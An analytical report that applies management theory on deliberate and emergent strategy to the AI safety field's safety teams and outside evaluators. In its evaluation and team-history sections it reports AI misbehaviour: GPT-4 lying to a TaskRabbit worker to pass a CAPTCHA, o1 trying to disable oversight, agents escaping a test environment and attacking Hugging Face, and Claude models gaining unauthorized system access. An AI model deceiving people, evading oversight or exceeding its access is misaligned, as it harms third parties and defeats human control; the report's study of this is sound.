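# Has the AI Safety Field's Strategy Been Emergent or Designed?

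## What is an emergent strategy, and can a field with no one in charge have one?

The AI safety field is a loose collection of companies, charities, university groups, funders and government offices whose staff try to prevent advanced AI from doing severe harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways nobody wanted. This report mostly examines four of the field's practices. AI companies employ safety teams to study how their own models might fail. Outside evaluation organizations test models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Several developers have published capability-threshold policies, which tie required safeguards to what their models can do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy. Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, technical bodies that study and test advanced AI but usually have no power to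 regulate it.

Nobody runs the AI safety field, and it has no headquarters, common budget or membership list. Yet its four practices fit together well enough that an outsider could take them for parts of one plan, and some critics think a small network of funders and researchers designed much of the arrangement. To judge that claim, we need to know what a strategy is and how an organization could develop one that nobody planned. Management scholars worked on that problem in the 1970s and 1980s, with single organizations in mind.

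### Strategy as a pattern

Henry Mintzberg, a management scholar at McGill University, set out the central idea in *Patterns in Strategy Formation* in 1978. He objected to the usual definition of strategy as a plan that leaders make before they take particular decisions. Researchers who start from that definition will find strategies only where they find plans. He proposed defining strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". A researcher could then search decades of an organization's decisions for periods of consistency, and ask separately whether anyone had intended that consistency. He reported two such studies. One followed the German carmaker Volkswagen for four decades, starting in 1934, and the other followed American policy in Vietnam between 1950 and 1973.

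Mintzberg later replaced "decisions" with "actions", and *Tracking Strategies*, a collection of his studies, defines realized strategy as a pattern in a stream of actions. The change helps anyone studying organizations from outside, because what a company did is often on record, whereas what its managers decided, and when, usually has to be inferred. The book follows most of its subjects for three or four decades and one for a century and a half.

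Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, turned the idea into a small vocabulary of five terms. An intended strategy is what an organization's leaders plan to do before they act. The realized strategy is the pattern that an observer can find afterwards in what the organization did. Organizations usually carry out some of what they intend, and that portion is deliberate strategy. Whatever they abandon, or events prevent, is unrealized strategy. The realized pattern normally also contains something that formed without any prior intention, or in spite of one, and this is emergent strategy. The terms add up in two ways:

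intended = deliberate + unrealized

realized = deliberate + emergent

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the sums only illustrate the idea, but they help prevent two mistakes. The first is assuming that a later pattern came from a plan just because the plan existed. The second is assuming that an organization had no strategy because its plan failed, when its members may have fallen into a different but consistent way of acting.

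Canada's National Film Board, one of the organizations Mintzberg tracked, is an example. In the early 1950s its staff were arguing over whether to make films for television. One film-maker went ahead and made a short series. Colleagues did the same, and within months the Board had a television strategy that its management had never chosen.

Perfectly deliberate and perfectly emergent strategies are both rare. Mintzberg and Waters set three conditions for a perfectly deliberate strategy. The organization must have had precise intentions, detailed enough that nobody could doubt what its members wanted before they acted. Virtually everyone in it must have shared those intentions, either as their own or because they accepted them from their leaders. And events must have followed the intentions exactly, with no interference from markets, technology or politics, which in practice means that the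 environment was perfectly predictable, entirely benign or under the organization's control. A perfectly emergent strategy requires only consistent action over time with no intention behind the consistency. This is almost as hard to find, because someone in an organization usually acts with some intention.

It follows that "a mixture of the two" is nearly always a true answer to the question in this report's title and never a very informative one. One wants to know which parts were deliberate, and on whose account. (Whether leaders should then plan less is a separate matter, over which Mintzberg later fought with the planning theorist Igor Ansoff.)

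### From planned to imposed

Mintzberg and Waters placed eight types of strategy from their research along the line between purely deliberate and purely emergent strategy. In a planned strategy, leaders write down detailed intentions and use budgets and controls to carry them out, which works only in fairly predictable conditions. An entrepreneurial strategy is one leader's personal vision, which the leader can revise at will. In an ideological strategy, people share beliefs so thoroughly that they act alike without detailed orders. Mintzberg and Waters put this type toward the deliberate end because the members collectively intend the pattern. In a process strategy, leaders control hiring and structure but leave the substance to the people they have put in place. An unconnected strategy belongs to an enclave, such as a laboratory or a regional office, whose members follow their own pattern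 and ignore or defy the center. The pattern can be wholly deliberate for the enclave and still be emergent for the organization.

Umbrella, consensus and imposed strategies matter most for a field without a center, and they need more room.

Under an umbrella strategy, leaders with only partial control set broad aims or boundaries and let others work out the actions within them. A company's directors might decide to sell only expensive, high-quality goods and let its divisions choose the goods. Mintzberg and Waters described this type as deliberately emergent, because the leaders intend for others to come up with things the leaders did not foresee. When someone acts outside the boundary, the leaders can stop them, ignore them for a while to see what happens, or move the boundary. The closest parallel in a field is a large funder that has a general aim and supports whatever its grantees think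 will serve it. But a funder has weaker remedies than a company's directors. It can end a grant, but it has no control over an organization that never took its money.

A consensus strategy forms when many actors converge on the same pattern without central direction. They watch one another, adjust, and keep what seems to work, until they share a way of acting that few of them would have predicted. The television films at the Film Board came about this way. An ideological strategy can look identical from outside, since it also consists of many people doing similar things with nobody in command. But in an ideological strategy people act on an intention they already share, while in a consensus strategy the actions come first and a shared intention may or may not follow. The distinction matters for the AI safety field because many of its early participants did share beliefs. Mintzberg and Waters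 allowed that some actors may promote a consensus energetically and even bargain for it. They still saw it as owing more to collective action than to collective intention, so finding an energetic promoter does not by itself show that a consensus strategy was planned.

An imposed strategy comes from outside the organization. A powerful outsider may order it, as when a Canadian government minister made the state-owned airline Air Canada buy a particular type of aircraft. Circumstances can also leave an organization almost no choice, as when an airline buys jets because all its competitors have. Mintzberg and Waters put imposed strategies at the emergent end because the organization's own members did not intend the pattern, although they may later adopt it and pursue it on purpose. The minister, however, intended it from the start, so whether a strategy is deliberate or emergent can depend on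 whose intentions one considers. This is a minor complication when studying a single organization, but it is most of the difficulty when studying a field.

### When the unit is a field

Mintzberg studied single organizations: six in business, two in government, an architectural firm, a university and one professor at that university. The nearest he came to a field was probably the United States government in Vietnam, whose departments, armed services and successive presidents pulled in different directions, but that government had one president at a time. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation*, he gave leadership the job of mediating between a changing environment and the momentum of a bureaucracy. A field also has a changing environment and plenty of momentum, but nobody in it has that job, so speaking of a field's strategy stretches his vocabulary.

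Whether a company's strategy is deliberate depends on the intentions of its leaders, or on intentions shared by enough members to be treated as the company's own. In a field, several actors have intentions that often conflict, and none of them speaks for the rest. So a strategy can be called deliberate only with respect to a particular actor. Suppose a charity's staff planned for AI companies to adopt a certain policy, and a company's managers then adopted it because a customer insisted. The policy is an imposed strategy for the company and a deliberate one for the customer. The charity got the outcome it wanted, but its plan didn't bring it about.

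Company leaders can also give orders, hire, fire and set budgets. Those who want to shape a field have to use grants, persuasion, example, staff placements or laws, and most of these leave the other party free to refuse. By the three conditions above, a perfectly deliberate strategy for a whole field is close to impossible, because competitors, governments and critics would all have to hold the same precise intention. A critic who says that a network planned the field can hardly mean this. The more modest claim worth testing is that a few connected people had specific intentions for other organizations, and that those intentions caused a good part of what the organizations did.

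Much also depends on which organizations one counts as part of the field. Law and payroll determine who belongs to a company, but the observer chooses the boundaries of a field, and that choice can settle the answer in advance. The same conduct will look planned if one counts only organizations that share a funder and a circle of friends, but unplanned if one counts every company, ministry and university group that has done something similar. Anyone who claims to have found a plan, or to have found none, should say which organizations they counted.

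One actor can design a practice without anyone designing the field's overall pattern, which also depends on how practices spread and fit together. For example, a charity's staff may carefully draft a model policy and persuade one company to adopt it, but play no part in the next five companies' decisions to do the same. They may also never have considered that a government would found a testing institute, whose work the policy would come to rely on.

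One objection is that the word "strategy" becomes empty if it covers any regularity in what many organizations do. Firms in an industry often raise prices in the same month, and few people would call that the industry's strategy. The objection has some force against Mintzberg's definition, which requires consistency but does not mention purpose. The word still seems defensible for the AI safety field because its organizations say they share the aim of reducing harm from AI and adopt the four practices to achieve it, though they disagree about means and motives. The word fits less well where a company adopts a practice only to look good.

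### How organizations come to resemble each other

Many organizations can end up doing the same thing without anyone having told them to. The standard account of why is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell. It studies the organizational field, which is all the organizations that make up a recognized area of institutional life, such as suppliers, customers, regulators and producers of similar goods. DiMaggio and Powell noticed the paradox that in such fields "rational actors make their organizations increasingly similar as they try to change them". Each manager makes a reasonable change, and together the changes make the organizations alike, though no manager intended that. DiMaggio and Powell described the process in other words, but it is emergent strategy.

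DiMaggio and Powell traced the likeness among organizations to three processes, which this report calls channels of imitation. In the coercive process, organizations yield to pressure from those they depend on, through a law, a contract term or a funder's expectation. In the mimetic process, organizations that are uncertain what to do copy others, usually ones that appear successful. In the normative process, organizations hire from the same professions, whose members learned the same methods in the same places and carry them from job to job.

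More than one channel can act on an organization at once. *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) retells a case that DiMaggio and Powell observed at WNET, the New York public television station, when the Reagan administration was cutting the government funding it relied on. The station had reason to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington. It was also uncertain about its future and brought in consultants, who recommended replacing its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure. It ended up looking much like any other broadcaster. DiMaggio and Powell compared consulting firms to Johnny Appleseed because they spread a few models of organization across the country. Consultants and managers made each reorganization deliberately, but no consultant needed to intend that American organizations in general should grow alike.

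DiMaggio and Powell also hypothesized that organizations grow more alike where they depend on a few sources of money, their goals are ambiguous, their technology is poorly understood, and their professional ties are dense. The AI safety field seems to meet all four conditions. A few large donors have funded much of its independent work, people in the field disagree about what would count as making AI safe, researchers only partly understand how their own models work, and staff move readily between companies, charities and government. By this reasoning, one would expect the field's organizations to grow alike even if nobody planned it, so their similarity is weak evidence for a plan.

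Similarity among organizations is also weak evidence against a plan. A person with a plan and some money could use every one of these channels on purpose, by attaching conditions to grants, publishing a template for uncertain managers to copy, and training people whom other organizations will hire. The channels explain how a practice spreads, but not whether anyone spread it deliberately. Beckert (2010) argues that the same mechanisms can also make organizations diverge. Two organizations under pressure from different patrons, or copying different models, may become less alike. So one has to check that adopters took up the same practice and not just the same name for it.

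### Three questions to ask of each practice

The sections on the four practices each examine who intended the practice beforehand and in what words, how others later came to adopt it, and whether the result matched the intention.

Whether an outcome was intended depends on what people planned beforehand. Documents from before the event, such as proposals, grant descriptions and published essays, are much better evidence of this than recollections, because people who look back on a success tend to remember having planned it. (Honda's entry into the American motorcycle market is the famous case in which a tidy account differed from the participants' memories.) People can also understate their planning when a plan would be embarrassing to admit. The exact wording of the documents matters because a vague intention matches almost any outcome. Someone who wrote in 2015 that companies should take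 AI safety seriously did not thereby plan the safety teams of 2023, but someone who wrote that a company should appoint a particular kind of team with particular powers may have.

An organization that adopted a practice later may have got it from others, through one channel or another, or worked it out for itself. The order of dates, borrowed wording, job moves, contract terms, and the reasons adopters gave at the time all help show which happened. Independent invention is hard to prove in a small field where people read the same essays, so claims of it deserve some suspicion.

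A match between intention and result is not enough to show that a strategy was deliberate. In a field where people write many proposals, one of the proposals will resemble whatever ends up happening, and an observer will be able to find it in hindsight. The pattern counts as deliberate strategy only if the intention helped cause it. Deciding whether it did means judging what would probably have happened without the intention, and that judgment is sometimes uncertain.

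In this report, a practice takes hold if it spreads to several actors, persists, and changes what they do. These are separate tests because a practice often meets one without meeting the others. It can spread to a dozen companies within a year and vanish the year after, or last for decades in wording alone. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for cases like the second, where an organization adopts the outward form of a practice but its conduct stays much the same. Decoupling is a particular danger when adoption is public and conduct is private, as is the case at most AI companies.

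An invented case illustrates the questions. Five software firms adopt the same rule: an outside laboratory must test each product before release, and the firm must hold back any product that fails. A year before any firm adopted the rule, the founder of one of them, Alder, wrote a memo proposing that every firm in the industry do so. Here are the five firms two years after the last one adopted it.

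| Firm | How it came to the rule | Two years on | Has the rule delayed a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Its founder proposed it in the memo | In force | Yes |
| Birch | A ministry that buys most of its products demanded it | In force | No; its chosen laboratory has never failed a product |
| Cedar | Unsure what to do, it copied Alder's text | Dropped | No |
| Dogwood | It hired Alder's head of testing, who brought the rule with her | In force | Yes |
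| Elm | Its engineers devised it after an accident, knowing nothing of the others | In force | Yes |

At Alder the rule is a deliberate strategy, because the founder clearly intended it beforehand and put it in precise words. The other firms arrived at it in four ways: pressure from a customer, copying under uncertainty, shared staff, and independent invention. Across the industry, the pattern is closest to a consensus strategy, though at Birch the strategy was imposed.

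The founder wanted five firms to hold back products that fail, and three did. Elm and Birch would have had the rule without the memo, Birch because its ministry had its own reasons for it. Cedar and Dogwood probably would not have, and Cedar later gave it up. So Dogwood is probably the only firm besides his own where the founder's deliberate strategy worked. The rule spread to five firms, persisted at four and changed conduct at three. An observer who had only the memo and the list of five adopters would have concluded that the plan succeeded completely.

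The verdict would change if a few of the facts were different. Suppose Alder's founder had lobbied the ministry, and the official who wrote the demand on Birch had taken the idea from him. Birch's adoption would then also trace back to the memo, because the founder would have influenced Birch through its customer, even if nobody at Birch had heard of him. Suppose instead that the founder wrote the memo after Elm and Birch had acted, and backdated it. His claim to have foreseen the industry's rule would be false, but his influence on Cedar and Dogwood would be just as large. Or suppose the observer had interviewed only people at Alder, Cedar and Dogwood, who all know one another. The rule would then seem to have a single source, because the sample would leave out the two firms that arrived at it in other ways.

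## How did AI companies come to have safety teams?

Company safety teams, much like the rule at the invented firm Alder, began with founders who had strong opinions, though the real founders wrote nothing as exact as Alder's memo. They said that advanced AI might be extremely dangerous and that careful people should be the ones building it. Teams with their own staff and research problems mostly came later, and the founding statements of the two oldest companies don't mention them.

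### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The next year Legg told an interviewer for LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place, that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got it to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. The board was a planned safety institution, but Google never disclosed its members. The institution that lasted was a group of technical researchers that formed around Legg over the following years.

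Rivalry with DeepMind helped produce OpenAI. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* that Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded it in 2015 partly because they thought Google's purchase of DeepMind had put AI under dangerous corporate control. In their announcement, they promised to benefit humanity as a whole but did not mention a safety team. OpenAI got one through hires such as Dario Amodei, who arrived from Google in 2016, having just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. That paper turned worries about dangerous AI into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on, such as how to stop a system from exploiting loopholes in its goal.

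An outside funder also wanted influence over OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million. The foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation said at the time that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. The grant may have strengthened OpenAI's safety work but can't have started it, because Amodei had arrived the year before.

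In 2017 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI worked with Legg and Jan Leike, a safety researcher at DeepMind, to develop a method for training AI systems from people's judgments of their behavior. Amodei wanted to try it on language models, which were then too weak to discuss human values, so his researchers helped to train larger ones. The journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed him in 2019, reports that this work contributed to GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT. She also reports that Geoffrey Irving, a leading member of OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and brought a memo arguing for bigger language models.

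### Anthropic

Seven OpenAI employees, led by Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees say the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had fallen out personally.

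Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many belonged to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. The safety team was therefore a deliberate strategy. It was also close to what Mintzberg and Waters called an ideological strategy, since the staff already shared a concern about AI risk when they joined.

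It is harder to establish whether the founders also meant other companies to follow. A spokesperson told Nolan in November 2026 that Anthropic had sought "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies would compete to be careful. Its leaders were using the phrase by 2023, but that was two years after the founding, and it is a flattering way to describe starting a competitor. Anthropic's most visible effect on OpenAI's safety work was that OpenAI lost some of the people doing it.

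### Superalignment

OpenAI rebuilt its safety team. It hired Leike from DeepMind in early 2021, and in July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist. The team's job was to find out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI gave it four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then.

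Sutskever and Leike wanted the team because they thought such systems might arrive within the decade. The company had other reasons. Its announcement was also a job advertisement, and Olson counts it among the grand statements about human welfare that AI companies make to claim the moral high ground over rivals.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, three years before its deadline. Sutskever and Leike left. Leike complained publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. He then took a similar job at Anthropic, whose commitment to safety appears to have attracted several well-known researchers, according to Fortune (2025). A former researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people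 at most tasks) had left.

This plan was one of the most precise in the field's history, with named leaders, a budget and a date, but OpenAI carried out little of it, making it a clear case of unrealized strategy. The people continued the work elsewhere. Leike had now done much the same work at three companies, an example of DiMaggio and Powell's normative channel.

Executives also have a reason to keep a safety team, whether or not they share its fears, because staff can leave. Lazzaro (2024) suggested in a May article for Fortune that growing distrust of Altman might be helping Anthropic recruit. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues more generally in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make hiring harder. Wiblin wants more people to exploit that fear, so he has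 a stake in the claim, but the movement of staff from OpenAI to Anthropic supports it. Companies can slow such moves. Google DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to clauses that bar them from joining a rival for six to twelve months, as the same 2025 Fortune report noted.

### Meta and xAI

If researchers spread the idea of a safety team by moving between companies, safety teams should be weakest at the companies few of them joined. Meta fits this. Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, dismissed the idea that AI might threaten humanity's existence. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team, which had worked on present-day harms, and moved most of its members to product work. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists a Meta team for the safety of more advanced systems only from 2025, with about five people. Meta hired heavily from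 OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic that year. The recruits may have brought the idea with them, though the dates alone can't prove it.

xAI is a more awkward case. Musk, its founder, had warned about AI for years, and when he started the company in July 2023 he took on Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had just organized a public statement on the risk of extinction. VentureBeat's *Doomer advisor joins Musk’s xAI* treated the appointment as the clearest sign yet that all four leading laboratories were bringing such ideas to the mainstream. But an adviser is not a team, and two years later McAleese's list of 70 technical safety organizations did not include xAI. A worried founder evidently isn't enough, even with good connections to the field.

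Safety teams may also have a second origin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Meta, Google and Twitter had earlier hired idealistic workers to build safeguards into their products. If those workers count, companies were setting up safety teams without help from the small network of people who worried about future AI. That network looks like the source only if "safety" means preventing severe harm from advanced systems, which is the sense that matters here.

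### How much of the field works at Anthropic?

By 2026 some people in AI safety thought Anthropic had absorbed most of the field. *Have we already lost?* (2026) is the best-known statement of this view. Its writer, who had helped draft the first proposal for capability-threshold policies, thought that Anthropic was already the largest employer of "skill-weighted AI Safety talent" in 2024, though with less than half of it, and that it clearly had a majority by 2026. This measure counts a highly skilled researcher for more than a beginner. The essay gives no count or weights, so the claim is an insider's impression.

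The writer also concluded that, because of Anthropic's commercial success and the departures from OpenAI, the safety community no longer had a real existence outside the company. Readers objected mainly to that. One called it an exaggeration, since many safety organizations aren't Anthropic. Another thought it false of governance, policy and public opinion but plausible for technical work. A third reader supplied a reason for the technical half: the behaviors most worth studying do not occur in small models, and the large companies publish late or not at all, so outsiders work at a disadvantage. (Others trace the field's distribution of talent to one strategic choice made in 2023, which is a larger claim.)

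An estimate by McAleese provides a partial check on the majority claim. In September 2025 he estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety worldwide, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He used team pages, LinkedIn and publications, and described the final figures as intuitive guesses. Readers thought the company numbers were too low, and one put DeepMind's team at over 40.

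Olson's March 2026 count is independent of the field. When the companies refused to give her figures, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search public sources for people doing safety work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3.4 percent, and 119 of them were at Anthropic. Glass.ai's broad definition included security, users' mental health and fellows on temporary contracts. Even so, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each called the estimate too low, though none offered a better one. Anthropic said its figure "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI.

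By Glass.ai's count, Anthropic employs just under a third of the safety staff at four companies. For Anthropic to have a majority of the talent, its average safety employee would have to count for more than twice as much as the average one at the other three, and for even more if universities, charities and government institutes were included. That could be true of technical research on the most advanced models, since several of the most experienced people moved to Anthropic, but it is hard to believe of the field as a whole.

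The companies' publications also give little support to the majority claim. In January 2026, *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* compared the companies' output and found that the safety share of Anthropic's had fallen steadily. It suggested that Anthropic's product teams might simply be publishing more. Safety researchers at DeepMind had told its writer that they found it relatively hard to get resources or permission to publish.

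Concentration has a drawback even if the majority claim is wrong, because if Anthropic makes a mistake about safety, many of the people best able to notice will be its employees. Anthropic's standing with the rest of the field has also fallen. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

### How long do the teams last?

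OpenAI has reorganized its safety work repeatedly. In December 2023, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*, a Safety Systems team dealt with misuse of existing models and a Superalignment team dealt with future ones. A third team, Preparedness, assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024 and a smaller team, AGI Readiness, that October. In July 2026 the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, and OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a research executive who had worked on safety at DeepMind. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second such merger in under two years.

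Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's own agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding it to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both sides accept that senior staff in several teams now handle biological, cyber and other risks separately. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, but Constantin objected that no single team now sees all the risks together.

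A company can break up a safety team without abandoning the team's work. Anthropic used much the same argument as OpenAI when it disputed Olson's count, saying that it embedded safety across its key teams rather than confining it to one function. Specialists who sit with the people building a model may well catch more problems, but they may also find it harder to object because they no longer have a leader whose whole job is to back them. Data on how often such objections succeed would settle the matter, but companies keep it private.

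Safety staff remain easy to remove. In early October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the independent evaluation organization that investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reports his account that OpenAI gave him only one reason, and only verbally, which was the way he had communicated with METR. OpenAI replied, in a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with it. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. Kommersant reports that David Robinson, whom it calls the head of OpenAI's safety department,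 also left that month and criticized the company's culture in The Atlantic.

Anthropic has had resignations too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, quit in February 2026. He was one of at least four senior people who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). But Anthropic has also recently moved staff into security and related work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, explained what the company was changing after Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. It had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. The moves began in April, according to Fortune (2026), so they started about three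 months or more before Anthropic disclosed those incidents. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the engineers as seconded, which suggests that some may go back.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next major model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. In eight months Anthropic had thus reassigned more than twice as many people as Glass.ai had counted on its entire safety staff. Much of this work is security, which involves keeping intruders out and models contained rather than studying whether a model has acquired dangerous aims.

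### Were the teams planned?

Before the teams existed, the people at Anthropic and the leaders of Superalignment had specific intentions for their own teams, while Legg and OpenAI's founders had only a general worry. No document from those years sets out a plan for every AI developer to have a safety team. Open Philanthropy came closest to planning for someone else's company, but the company it funded had already hired Amodei.

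Safety teams spread mostly because researchers who knew one another's work moved between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and did the same kind of job at each. Competition to hire these researchers gave executives their own reason to keep such jobs. Across the industry the pattern is emergent, though it began closer to an ideological strategy than a consensus one and became a more ordinary matter of hiring as the companies grew.

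Safety teams have spread to most of the leading Western developers, though only thinly to Meta and xAI. The work has lasted better than particular teams have. The weakest part of their record is their effect on how companies behave. Olson reports that former staff had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety concerns, and Anthropic's six-week delay was its chief executive's decision. Without Legg, Amodei and a few others, AI companies would probably still have hired people to prevent misuse, as social-media companies had done, but they would probably have been much slower to pay anyone to study whether a future model might deceive its makers.

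## Where did the independent evaluation organizations come from?

Safety researchers who work for an AI company can lose their jobs for objecting, which is one argument for having outsiders test its models. The first organization to regularly test companies' models came out of the same circle that staffed the companies' safety teams. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on training AI systems from people's judgments, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that worked mainly on theory. Beth Barnes, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, then set up a project at ARC to find out what the newest models could do.

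### Testing for escape

Barnes ran the project, which was named ARC Evals, and ARC kept it largely separate from its other research. ARC Evals listed two advisers on its early homepage, Christiano and Karnofsky. Karnofsky's foundation, Open Philanthropy, gave ARC about $1.5 million in 2022. The first two companies whose models ARC Evals tested were Anthropic and OpenAI. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and Barnes still owned OpenAI shares. She later sold them to reduce any conflict of interest, and had already made a binding pledge to give away 80 percent of her stake. ARC Evals was therefore separate from the companies but had close ties to the people who ran them.

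ARC Evals focused on what it called autonomous replication, a model's ability to keep itself running on a rented server, get money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview, Barnes explained that most technologies do limited harm because a person has to decide each time to use them. A power-seeking AI system that needed no such person would lack that limit.

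The testers gave a model a task, such as installing a language model on a server, and described the tools it could use. They then repeatedly asked it for its next action. They carried out safe actions and told the model the results, but faked the results of actions that could do harm. For example, when a model sent an email, a researcher intercepted it and wrote the reply. When the model got stuck, they changed the instructions or corrected certain kinds of mistakes to estimate how well it might do with better tools.

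In the best-known episode, GPT-4 asked a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. A person was operating the browser on the model's instructions, so the episode shows less independence than it seems to. After testing GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, Barnes concluded that neither could carry out the dangerous activities on its own, though each managed some of the steps. She also concluded that the testing was insufficient for many reasons. Her team had not been able to train GPT-4 further on the tasks, so they may have underestimated the model.

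In the interview, Barnes was also fairly specific about what she intended for other organizations. She wanted a company to have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model, as well as before releasing one, because use inside the company could be almost as risky as public use. Her team was drafting standards along these lines, and on its homepage it raised the possibility of certifying companies that met them. That September, the group published its proposal for threshold policies.

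### A nonprofit that was not an auditor

According to METR, the plan for it to leave ARC dates from September 2023, and it took its new name, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, on 4 December. It described itself then as finishing its "incubation" and becoming a standalone nonprofit.

In 2024, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* described METR's work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, correcting a common belief that METR was the industry's auditor. It listed the science of evaluation as METR's top priority. METR aimed to write test procedures that a government, a company's own team or another outside group could use. That July, Barnes described a broader purpose in Filan (2024), *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. She said METR's mission was to have the world "not be taken by surprise" by dangerous AI.

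In October 2024 METR received its first large institutional funding through the Audacious Project, which is run from the conference organization TED. By August 2026 it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it acknowledges that the companies give it large amounts of free access to their models. It can't test the best models without that access, so refusing the companies' money only partly removes its dependence on them.

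### Apollo and the later arrivals

Marius Hobbhahn and several colleagues announced Apollo Research in London in May 2023, about two months after Barnes published her account of the GPT-4 tests. They worried about a narrower problem, deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. They planned to look for it by testing models' behavior and studying their inner workings. Rethink Priorities, a research charity with roots in effective altruism, provided the legal home, and Open Philanthropy was an early funder.

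In 2024 Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and found that the model sometimes tried to switch off what it took to be an oversight mechanism. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, worked at Apollo before joining OpenAI.

Later evaluators had more varied origins. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, in Israel in 2023 to test what models can do in cyberattacks and how well developers have secured them. The company raised $80 million in 2025 in a round led by the venture capital firms Sequoia and Redpoint. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, both academic researchers, launched the nonprofit Transluce in 2024 to build open tools that let anyone examine how a model behaves. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI's AGI Readiness team until the company dissolved it, started the AI Verification and Evaluation Research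 Institute in January 2026. The institute promotes outside audits of AI developers but does not carry them out itself.

ARC Evals and Apollo fit the picture of a small network well, since they shared a funder, a philosophy and a labor market. Apollo's founders almost certainly knew about ARC Evals, though they chose to test for a different danger. Irregular fits much less well, because its founders saw the AI companies as customers and its large investors expect a return.

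### Did METR change course?

METR's purposes at three dates look like this:

| Source | Stated aim | Work with developers | Standards and threshold policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals, 2023 | Assess whether advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks | Testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models; perhaps certifying companies later | Exploring voluntary standards |
| Filan, 2024 | Keep the world from being taken by surprise | Working out which tests can rule out which dangers | Recommending threshold policies |
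| METR, 2026 | Publish evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes | Evaluations, investigations of incidents, other published assessments | Past work that many developers have built on |

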